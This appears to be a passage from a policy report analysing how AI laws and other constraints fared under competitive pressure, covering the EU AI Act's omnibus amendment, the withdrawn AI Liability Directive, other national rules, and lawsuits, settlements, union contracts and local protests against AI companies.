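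Federalism probably did more to defeat the moratorium, because it gave state laws organised defenders inside the president's own party. Most of Olson's unorganised residents would never have heard of Section 43201(c), but a governor has staff, access to senators and a personal interest in keeping the power to regulate. The 17 Republican governors could reach senators who would not have listened to EPIC. Federalism also kept the White House from cancelling state laws as it had cancelled Biden's order on AI.

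This defence is stronger for state authority in general than for any particular law. A governor who wants to keep the power to regulate AI may not want to use it, and Governor Polis of Colorado even supported the federal moratorium.

Public opinion has favoured regulation for some time. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey from early 2026 in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the Senate struck the moratorium months before that survey and more than a year before the exit poll, so neither measures what senators were responding to. Opinion seems to matter more since the midterms. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress are now "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of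 AI companies' spending. He works for a progressive advocacy group, but Trahan's move to a floor within weeks of the election is consistent with his claim.

The security scares of 2026 came too late to explain either failure in 2025. Bullock dates a change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and said it could carry out cyberattacks. Until then, Trump administration officials had mostly dismissed such risks and concentrated on blocking state safety laws. A series of AI-enabled hacks followed and added to public concern. These events made it harder to argue that states should stop regulating while Washington did nothing, which may be why the 2026 bills included audits and incident reports in exchange for preemption. They also made a federal law more likely, which increased the risk that state laws would be overridden. Supporters of preemption would have their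 best chance of enacting it after an attack serious enough to unite 60 senators behind a safety bill.

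## How the EU AI Act and other national rules fared under competition

The EU amended its AI Act in about eight months, even though the European Commission, the European Parliament and the Council must all agree to any change. That requirement should make the act among the hardest AI laws in the world to weaken. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, and they came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the act's main duties on high-risk systems were due to begin.

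The act took more than three years to pass. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must manage the software's risks, check its training data for bias, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show that it has done all this before the software goes on sale. Separate duties cover general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train. The act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates, so many of its duties had not yet taken effect when European politics turned against regulation.

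### What the amendment changed

The table compares the original act with the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). (An omnibus is a package that amends several laws at once.)

| Subject | Original act | After the amendment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | Duties start on 2 August 2026 | Duties start on 2 December 2027 | 16-month delay |
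| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices and toys | Duties start on 2 August 2027 | Duties start on 2 August 2028 | 12-month delay |
| AI in machinery | The act applies directly | The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028 | Moved to another law |
| Other products with their own safety laws | Both laws apply | The Commission can limit AI Act duties where the other law protects people equally well | Possible dilution |
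| AI counted as a safety component | Broad definition | Excludes AI used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people | Narrower reach |
| Staff training in AI | Companies ensure sufficient knowledge | Companies support learning, with no guaranteed level | Dilution |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Duty starts on 2 August 2026 | Systems already on sale have until 2 December 2026 | Four-month delay |
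| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | The same | None |
| Intimate images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems that make them, from 2 December 2026 | Stricter |
| Suppliers of AI for high-risk systems | Duty to help the company responsible for the system | More detailed duty, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Stricter |

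The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, survived intact. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

Most of the duties that legislators postponed or cut had not yet taken effect, and neither had Colorado's law. But the training duty had applied since February 2025, and legislators still weakened it, citing the burden on smaller companies. Being in force therefore doesn't guarantee that a duty will last, particularly if hardly anyone would miss it.

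The ban on sexual images shows that a package intended to lighten regulation can also tighten it. The Commission had not proposed the ban. It followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban covers apps designed to undress people in photographs. It also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures from it and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

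The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained exclusive responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's offices and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of European competition regulators. But a national authority that suspects one of these companies of a violation must now ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. A company seeking leniency can therefore focus on one office instead of 27 governments.

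### How a delay can become an exemption

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt from them unless their design later changes significantly. The original act set the cut-off for this exemption at 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the cut-off to the new start dates, which gives companies 16 more months to release exempt stand-alone systems and two more years to release exempt AI in products.

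The European Parliament and Council state that one lawful sale before the deadline for the high-risk duties is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could still be selling it to private employers in 2035 without meeting those duties. A rival that launched a similar tool in January 2028 would have to meet them from the start. Among exempted systems, only those intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

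How long the exemption lasts depends on how often companies redesign their systems. If 20% of exempt systems change significantly each year, about a third are still exempt after five years (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), compared with about 1% if 60% change each year. AI companies update their software frequently, so many of their systems may lose the exemption soon after the deadline, while a bank's credit-scoring formula could easily stay the same for a decade and remain exempt.

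It is also unclear what will count as a significant change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) discusses a closely related problem with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Their behaviour can drift during use, and it is hard to say when expected adaptation becomes a substantial modification.

The exemption may also discourage improvements. If a redesign that reduced bias were worth €1 million to the hiring company but triggered €3 million in compliance costs, the company would keep the old design. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply to the tool, but rejected applicants would lack the AI Act's safeguards.

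### Why the institutions agreed

The official explanation for the delay is that Europe was not ready. Technical standards turn general duties, such as accuracy, into specific tests, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. Nannini and colleagues found that only one of the seven main draft standards had completed its public consultation by early 2026. The standards bodies were aiming to finish at the end of that year. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), the head of a trade association for testing companies said that many governments had also missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the act. Without those authorities, nobody could approve the outside bodies that check certain systems.

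This evidence is fairly strong, partly because testing companies earn money from the act and so had little reason to exaggerate the problems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports the same delays. Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the original date practically impossible to meet.

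But late standards explain only part of the amendment. They gave legislators no reason to weaken the training duty or narrow the definition of a safety component, and they don't fully explain the length of the delay. According to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the Commission first proposed a movable start date. Stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after the Commission decided that the necessary standards or guidance were available. If it had decided that in January 2027, the duties would have begun in July, five months earlier than they now will. Parliament preferred fixed dates because companies could plan for them. An opinion discussed in Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* had also warned that movable dates could undermine legal certainty and people's rights.

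The wider changes fit better with the EU's campaign to make its economy more competitive. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the amendment to October 2024, when EU leaders called for action on two reports about Europe's economy, one of them by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi. The Commission has since proposed ten omnibus packages, including ones on farming, chemicals and defence. *Agreement reached* (2026), from the EPP Group, the largest party group in Parliament, said the group's main priority was to give companies more time and reduce red tape. Competition between economies therefore helped weaken the act, but these documents are mostly about the cost of doing business in Europe rather than losing a race to build the most powerful AI.

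Companies had asked for more than they got. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the duties on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed one, though only for high-risk systems. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated that technology companies were spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers all digital policy and does not measure what the lobbying achieved. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reports that critics saw the deal as Europe caving in to Big Tech. But the deal did little for the largest American developers, because their general-purpose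 models received no relief and the AI Office gained new powers over them.

The same facts count against American pressure as the main cause. EU leaders asked for simpler rules before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in early 2025 that the push came from Europe's own wish to compete, but she would probably have said so in any case, so the timing is better evidence. American pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to reopen the act. Trump threatened tariffs in August 2025 against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies, and the Financial Times reported that November that EU officials had discussed changes to the AI Act with his administration.

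### A deadline that weakened the veto

Parliament could have blocked the delay by doing nothing, but the high-risk duties would then have begun on 2 August 2026 without the standards that companies needed. Suppose a member of Parliament wanted the rules at 6 on the earlier scale of strictness and thought that starting them unprepared would amount to a 9. This member would accept anything down to 3, which is as far from 6 as 9 is, and so would accept a delayed law rated 4. The approaching start date weakened the rule's defenders much as an expiring budget does, except that the default was too strict for them instead of too lenient.

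Parliament still used its bargaining power. According to the consultancy iason, the final deal restored two safeguards. Providers must register a system in a high-risk area even if they consider it exempt, although the entry is now shorter. They may also use sensitive personal data to look for bias only when strictly necessary. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a dispute over AI in products delayed an agreement expected in late April 2026. The compromise on 7 May removed machinery from the act's direct scope but left most other products within it.

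Parliament adopted its own position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Many of the members who supported it did not vote for the final text in June.

| Party group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
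| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| All members who voted | 423 | 57 | 174 |

These figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, and the totals include smaller groups and members who belong to no group. Three-quarters of the Greens who voted supported the amendment. Many of them probably preferred a delay that came with new bans over high-risk duties that companies could not yet follow. Most of the abstentions came from the right. French members were especially reluctant, and 57 of the 73 who voted abstained. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, sees growing political divisions behind the comfortable majority.

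### Cosmetic change or deregulation?

Some critics think the amendment did too little. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. Critics cited by Reuters think the amendment did too much, and a consumer advocate told Euronews that legislators should make compliance easier instead of cutting consumer rights.

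Raposo compares the amendment with the thorough reform she wanted, and most of the high-risk duties are still in the act. Consumer groups, by contrast, compare it with the protection people were due to receive in August 2026. Someone whom a hiring system unfairly rejects before the duties on such systems start in December 2027 gets no protection from them, and people rejected later may get none either if the system is exempt.

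Law firms have mostly taken a middle position. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) called the Commission's original proposal "calibration, not capitulation" and doubted that it showed Washington's influence replacing that of Brussels. National Law Review warned companies not to treat the final law as a regulatory pause. Firms that sell compliance advice have some incentive to tell clients the work is urgent, but the duties they list as unchanged are real.

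A second delay would support the view that the act is being gradually dismantled. The Legal 500 advises companies not to expect one, since the new dates are fixed and do not depend on standards being ready. However, the original date was also fixed, and in November 2026 the Commission had still not finished its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. If the standards are also late again, the EU institutions will face much the same choice in 2027 as in 2026, and companies will know that asking for more time can work.

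### The liability law that the EU withdrew

The Commission completely abandoned another AI law, the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the directive, complained that the withdrawal would benefit large technology companies at the expense of everyone else.

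The directive would have made it easier to prove fault and causation, two difficult parts of a lawsuit. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. If the company refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Once a claimant had established a breach that was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach did influence it. The company could have tried to disprove either presumption.

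An applicant who believes that a badly tested hiring system wrongly rejected her has to prove that the developer broke a duty, that this affected the system's output, and that the output caused her rejection. Suppose her lawyer puts the chances of proving these points at 80%, 40% and 80%, each assuming success on the ones before. Her chance of winning is about 26%. If the presumption raised the 40% to 85%, her chance would be about 54%, and far more lawyers would take the case.

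A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and includes its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. But it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone who lost a job or was refused a loan. The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator, and sometimes demand an explanation of a decision, but does not itself give them a right to compensation. Europe therefore relies more on regulators than it would have with the proposed AI Liability Directive, which is a weakness if those regulators lose the will to act.

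The Commission announced its plan to withdraw the proposal in the same week that Vice President Vance criticised European regulation in Paris, but the Commission had prepared its yearly programme beforehand, and member states had been making little progress on the proposal. The withdrawal didn't need a majority in Parliament, because the Commission can withdraw a proposal that legislators have not yet adopted. Once they have adopted a law, the Commission can only ask them to amend it.

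### Canada, Britain, South Korea and China

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" systems, lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who was about to resign, had Parliament suspended. Competition may help explain why the next government did not revive the bill, though it did not cause the lapse. That government's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and concentrate on the economic benefits of AI.

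In Britain, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models and won the 2024 election with a large majority. The new government could easily have passed a law without any other party's agreement, but it has not introduced the promised bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed it partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. The evidence that American pressure, or at least a wish to avoid a quarrel with the US, affected policy is stronger for Britain than for the EU. The government could also drop the plan quietly because there was no existing law to repeal.

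South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly adopted in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and it sets safety duties for high-impact systems and the largest models. But the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, so the grace period matters less for large developers than for small ones. It matters more as a precedent, since ministers could extend it without asking the legislature to amend the act.

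China has kept adding binding rules while competing with the United States. Its regulations on public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the authorities softened the 2023 rules before issuing them. The draft required providers to ensure that generated content was accurate, while the final version required them to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

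China's regulation of AI is some evidence against the claim that other countries must deregulate to keep up with it, but weaker evidence that public safety rules can withstand competition. Many of China's AI rules protect the Communist Party's control over information, which its leaders are unlikely to give up for faster growth. The leaders could also rewrite these rules quickly if their priorities changed.

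### Did competition change laws or stop them from passing?

In these cases, proposals fared much worse than enacted laws. The EU's proposed liability directive, Canada's bill and Britain's promised bill never became law. No government repealed an AI law, but the EU postponed and trimmed one, and South Korea held off on imposing fines under its own.

The theory of veto points would predict this pattern, since one reluctant participant can stop a proposal but cannot undo a law. The same worry about competitiveness could therefore stop the liability directive but only delay the AI Act. There are too few cases to say how large the difference is, and most proposals in every field fail, even without foreign competition. The failed proposals may also have had weaker support from the start.

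Competitive pressure affected even one of the best-protected AI laws in the world. Three institutions had to agree to any change, but concern about Europe's economy influenced all of them, so the veto points gave less protection than they seemed to offer. They best protected the part of the act that already applied to a few large developers, most of them American. European manufacturers and banks had much more to gain from delaying the high-risk duties, and their governments had seats in the Council.

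## How lawsuits, settlements, union contracts and protests fared

Authors, bereaved parents, film actors and small-town residents have all won concessions over AI without waiting for AI legislation. In the broadest study of such disputes, Pi and colleagues examined 43 cases and found that success was often partial or reversible.

### What the 43 disputes have in common

The researchers gathered 87 candidate cases by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "lawsuit", "strike" and "petition", and by adding cases from press coverage and two earlier academic collections. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, and stopped adding cases once new ones revealed no new patterns. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first coder on 12 cases, mostly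 because they had found more evidence, and the three then agreed on the facts.

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that shaped the results.

| Factor | When it helps challengers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution and tangibility of harm | They can trace a concrete harm to someone's decision | Job seekers' claims against Workday, whose screening software many employers use, are unresolved |
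| Coalition and visibility | Organised groups keep up public pressure | A 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI experiments drew wide attention but won nothing |
| Costs and alternatives | The other side can easily do something else | Britain dropped an exam-grading algorithm within days because it could use teachers' grades |
| Enforcement and jurisdiction | A court or regulator can compel obedience | Anthropic settled with authors, but Clearview AI has largely avoided paying European fines |
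| Framing | They link their own case to a wider problem or a legal right | Houston teachers argued that a secret scoring formula denied them due process |

Attribution matters most early in a dispute and enforcement matters most after a victory.

By the study's coding, companies or authorities abandoned the disputed system or project in 16 cases. In 13 others, the challengers had won nothing substantial, although nine of those disputes were ongoing. Some of the victories look less secure in the case histories than in the coding. For example, the study counts San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by city agencies as a reform and lists only 2019 as its date. But in March 2024 voters allowed the police to adopt surveillance tools and wait up to a year to seek approval, and a lawsuit that year accused officers of evading the ban by using civilians as proxies.

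The study also relies on public sources, so it over-represents disputes that journalists or courts noticed. If 40 visible disputes succeeded 70% of the time and 160 unnoticed ones succeeded 10% of the time, the overall success rate would be 22%, but a researcher who saw only the visible ones would report 70%. Many of the 43 disputes were with public agencies that used AI, so they are only indirect evidence about developers.

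### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over its use of pirated books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that AI companies may train on books they have lawfully bought but not on pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had about seven million pirated copies.

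US copyright law normally allows damages of at least $750 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. The case eventually covered 482,460 works, so damages could have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion. Even a 2% chance of the maximum meant an expected loss of more than $1.4 billion, close to the $1.5 billion for which the parties settled.

The settlement pays about $3,000 per work before costs and fees, according to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 20 July 2026). By then, copyright owners had claimed 91% of the works, and the owners of only 1,802 had opted out. The table shows what the settlement changes.

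| Conduct | Position after the settlement |
|---|---|
| Keeping the pirated files | Anthropic must destroy them and certify that it has done so |
| Past copying of the listed books to train models | The owners can no longer sue |
| Training on lawfully bought books | Still allowed under the 2025 ruling |
| Model outputs that copy a book | The owners can still sue |
| Any new copying from 25 August 2025 | The owners can still sue |
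| Past copying of books not on the list | The settlement does not affect the owners' claims |

Anthropic's settlement with authors does little to restrict what the company does next, which copyright law already limited. Anthropic had begun buying and scanning books in bulk before the authors sued, and the settlement does not require it to delete or retrain any model. The settlement is hard to reverse because a later government cannot restore deleted files or easily take back money already paid to authors. But Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the approval, and the last instalment is not due until September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026).

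The Anthropic settlement's effect on other developers is harder to judge. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that it sets no precedent. Authors sued Apple over pirated books on the day the settlement's terms became public, and some record companies later settled with the music generators Suno and Udio in deals that included licences. This is some evidence that one successful lawsuit encourages others. However, $1.5 billion was less than 1% of Anthropic's most recent valuation, $183 billion. A developer that expected pirated data to put it months ahead might still be willing to pay that much.

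### Clearview AI in Europe and Illinois

Clearview AI collects photographs of people from the internet and sells facial recognition searches to police forces. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it a total of €95.7 million between 2022 and 2024. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that noyb, an Austrian privacy group, says the company has not paid. If Clearview expected only a 5% chance of having to pay, those fines would deter it about as much as a €4.8 million fine it was sure to pay.

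Pi and colleagues contrast this with the Anthropic case. Both cases involved well-documented harm and active coalitions, but only the authors who sued Anthropic had a court with power over the company.

European campaigners and regulators have since targeted the people who run Clearview. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where managers could face prison, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. The head of the Dutch regulator said he would investigate whether he could fine the managers personally, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. But managers who stayed out of Europe would be much harder to punish.

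An Illinois law led Clearview to change its business. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get consent before they collect a fingerprint or face scan, and it lets people sue over violations. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, Clearview argued that the law did not apply to a company based in New York, but the court disagreed. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses nationwide. It also agreed not to sell to Illinois police and other state agencies for five years. In a separate case, it gave the plaintiffs a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. By contrast, it has left larger European fines unpaid.

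### How Illinois cut the damages

Illinois courts made the biometric law stronger than legislators probably expected. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that people could sue over a violation even if it caused them no other harm. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case about face recognition in users' photos, and in November 2021 it announced that it would shut the system down.

In 2023 the court held that a company breaks the law every time it scans someone without consent, not only the first time. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. An employee who scanned a finger twice a day, 250 days a year, for five years could therefore claim at least $2.5 million. White Castle, the hamburger chain in the case, said it might owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The court acknowledged the problem and suggested that legislators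 revisit the law.

In August 2024 Illinois amended its biometric privacy law to limit each person to a single award against a company for repeated scans of the same kind. An employee scanned many times could now claim only $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or deliberate. The amendment weakened the penalty, but companies still need consent and people can still sue, a right that business groups had failed to remove in sixteen years of trying. The size of the potential awards helped the law's opponents more than their earlier lobbying had, which fits Lancieri's warning that private lawsuits can provoke a reaction.

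Texas passed a similar biometric law in 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general first sued under it in 2022, against Facebook's owner, Meta, after private plaintiffs in Illinois had won their $650 million. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024. An official can thus win more than private plaintiffs, but Texans waited 13 years for one to sue. Comparing the two states comes close to testing whether a private right of action makes a rule more durable, though two states are a small sample.

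### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In February 2024 a 14-year-old user, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after a final conversation with one of them. His mother sued that October, other families followed in December, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. A federal judge declined to accept this argument at an early stage and let most of the case proceed.

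In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. Pi and colleagues note that the company made this broader change before any of the individual lawsuits was resolved. They also credit public-interest groups with coordinating the lawsuits, which drew attention to a recurring danger. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with several of the families.

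Character.AI made the product change itself, so it is not an external legal constraint. The company could let minors back in if the threat of lawsuits faded, and because it settled, no court issued a ruling that would have bound it or guided other courts. But parents, including Setzer's mother, campaigned for a California law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and lets injured people sue. The law does not ban minors, so it is weaker than Character.AI's own policy, but it also binds the company's competitors.

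### Fourteen years in Idaho

The Idaho lawsuit over care budgets, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, shows how much can go wrong after challengers win. Adults with developmental disabilities sued in January 2012, saying the state had cut their benefits by as much as 40% and called its formula a trade secret. A judge blocked the cuts, restoring about $30 million a year, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. In 2016 he ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy constitutional due process, and the state agreed to replace it.

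| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | The court approved the settlement, which aimed for a new system by 2019 |
| December 2020 | The court set a deadline of June 2022 |
| June 2022 | Idaho missed the deadline |
| August 2023 | The court ruled that Idaho could not keep the new assessment's manual secret |
| November 2024 | The court appointed a special master, an outside expert, to help finish the work |
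| March 2025 | The court held the state's health department in contempt |
| January 2026 | A state budget paper described the department as "back to square one" |

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* of March 2025 accepts that state officials had made serious efforts, but faults them for postponing the new system on their own when federal pandemic funding came with extra conditions. They could have asked the court for more time. The publisher of the new assessment then refused to release its manual, and stopped working with Idaho when the court ruled for the plaintiffs. The settlement did not bind the publisher, which owned the tool. An AI developer could leave a customer in the same position by withdrawing a disputed product instead of opening it to inspection.

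A clerical mistake almost let Idaho escape enforcement of its settlement. Federal courts can enforce a settlement directly only if they keep the power to do so or make its terms part of an order. In 2017 the judge forgot to sign the order that would have done this, and Idaho argued that it therefore could not be in contempt. The judge rejected the argument, partly because the settlement itself preserved his power to enforce it, and entered the missing order eight years late.

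He imposed a mild penalty, requiring the state to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers to monitor its work for a year. He refused to strengthen the temporary protections because he thought that would cause further delay, and he said federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising such settlements.

Those temporary protections have reduced the harm from the delay. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that until the new system is ready, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011. People negotiating a settlement with an AI company could ask for a similar default, such as a ban on using the disputed system until its replacement passes a test.

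Idaho's legislators have found another way to save money, by cutting payments to care providers. They raised these payments in 2022, partly to prepare for the new system, then took back part of the increase in 2026 because the system had never been introduced. Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that this and an earlier cut reduced payment rates for one type of home support by 10%, and that one provider warned of closures. The lawsuit protected people's budgets but could not guarantee that they would find someone to provide the care.

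### Google's employees and two government contracts

Google began work in 2017 on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and some resigned. That June the company said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Google could leave Maven easily because the contract was about to expire. It did not have that option with Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract that it and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Employees objected to Nimbus for years, and Google fired about 50 of them after sit-ins in April 2024.

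The Nimbus contract supports the claim that legally binding commitments last, but it protected the customer from the protesters. The employees had no comparable contract. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and that July the Pentagon awarded it an AI contract worth up to $200 million. The Maven protest had ended one project, but its wider effect on company policy lasted less than seven years.

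### The Hollywood contracts

American screenwriters and actors got their demands into contracts after striking in 2023, the writers for 148 days and the actors for 118. Under the writers' agreement, a studio cannot reduce someone's pay or credit by treating AI-generated text as a writer's work, or require a writer to use AI. The actors' agreement requires consent and payment before a studio makes or uses a digital replica of a performer.

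These clauses bind studios, not AI developers. A company that trains a video model on films has signed neither agreement, so a performer whose face appears in the model's output has to rely on other law. The writers' union reserved the right to argue that studios may not use its members' scripts for training, but it did not win a ban. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which makes an image generator, under copyright law to stop it from copying their characters. The contracts can still affect developers indirectly, because a studio is less likely to buy a tool it cannot freely use.

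The writers' contract ran until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June. The clauses stayed in force until then, but this is weak evidence of durability because the studios had no right to drop them sooner. The renegotiation was a harder test, with pay and health insurance also at stake. In a study published in June 2026, Pi and colleagues still class the dispute as ongoing. They also report that Equity, the British actors' union, began balloting its members over AI scanning in December 2025, so the American contracts did not settle the matter elsewhere.

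### Data centres

Residents have had some of their quickest successes against data centres, where local authorities often control the land. In Peculiar, Missouri, a developer required confidentiality agreements that kept elected officials from telling residents about its plans. Residents organised against the project, and it was abandoned within the year.

Opponents in Tucson, Arizona, achieved less. In August 2025 the city council unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre known as Project Blue. The developer went ahead with plans to build on the same land under county rules, using a cooling system that needed less water. If a company applies to build at five sites, and each application has an independent 40% chance of being refused, the chance that all five are refused is only about 1%. Local opposition can still raise costs and cause delays, and it could limit AI development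 more seriously if many communities acted at once, though it doesn't control how a company uses the computers it installs.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, and a nonprofit board still controlled its business in December 2024, when the company proposed a new structure that would have ended that control. State attorneys general can go to court to protect charitable assets. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of both states. Charities, former employees and academics urged them to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and in October the two officials allowed a revised restructuring on several conditions:

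- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The committee's power to stop a release goes further than anything in California's SB 53, and no legislature had to approve it. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit, and at the time of the restructuring all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the business. The attorneys general do not decide whether a model is safe. They had the most influence before they approved the deal, when OpenAI needed their agreement to attract investors. If the company later ignored a condition, they would have to sue,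 and a successor with other priorities might choose not to. Members of the public generally cannot enforce the conditions.

Few other developers could face similar terms. Anthropic, Google and Meta have never been charities, so restructuring them would not give a state official the same opportunity to impose conditions.

### How these results compare with laws

The table sets these results beside two state-imposed rules.

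| Constraint | Who is bound | Time to a result | How it can weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | One developer, mainly for past conduct | About two years to final approval | Appeals could disturb it |
| Illinois biometric law | Companies that collect biometric data from people in Illinois | Often several years for each lawsuit | Legislators cut damages in 2024 |
| Character.AI's age limit | Nobody, since the company adopted it | About a year after the first lawsuit | The company can change it |
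| Idaho settlement | One state agency | Unfinished after 14 years | Delay and budget cuts |
| End of Google's work on Maven | Nobody, since the company chose to leave | A few months | Google can take new military work |
| Hollywood contracts | Studios | Strikes of four to five months | The unions must renew them |
| Data-centre refusals | One project on one site | Often less than a year | The developer can build elsewhere |
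| OpenAI conditions | One developer | About ten months | Attorneys general may not enforce them |
| California SB 53 | All frontier developers | About a year from bill to first duties | Legislators or Congress can change it |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Developers selling in the EU | More than four years from proposal to first duties | The EU institutions can amend them |

State-imposed rules have a clear advantage in scope. SB 53 covers every frontier developer, including those nobody has sued, and continues to apply to new models. Most of the settlements and contracts cover one company or group of employers. Illinois is the exception because its legislature wrote a general duty into law and let the public enforce it.

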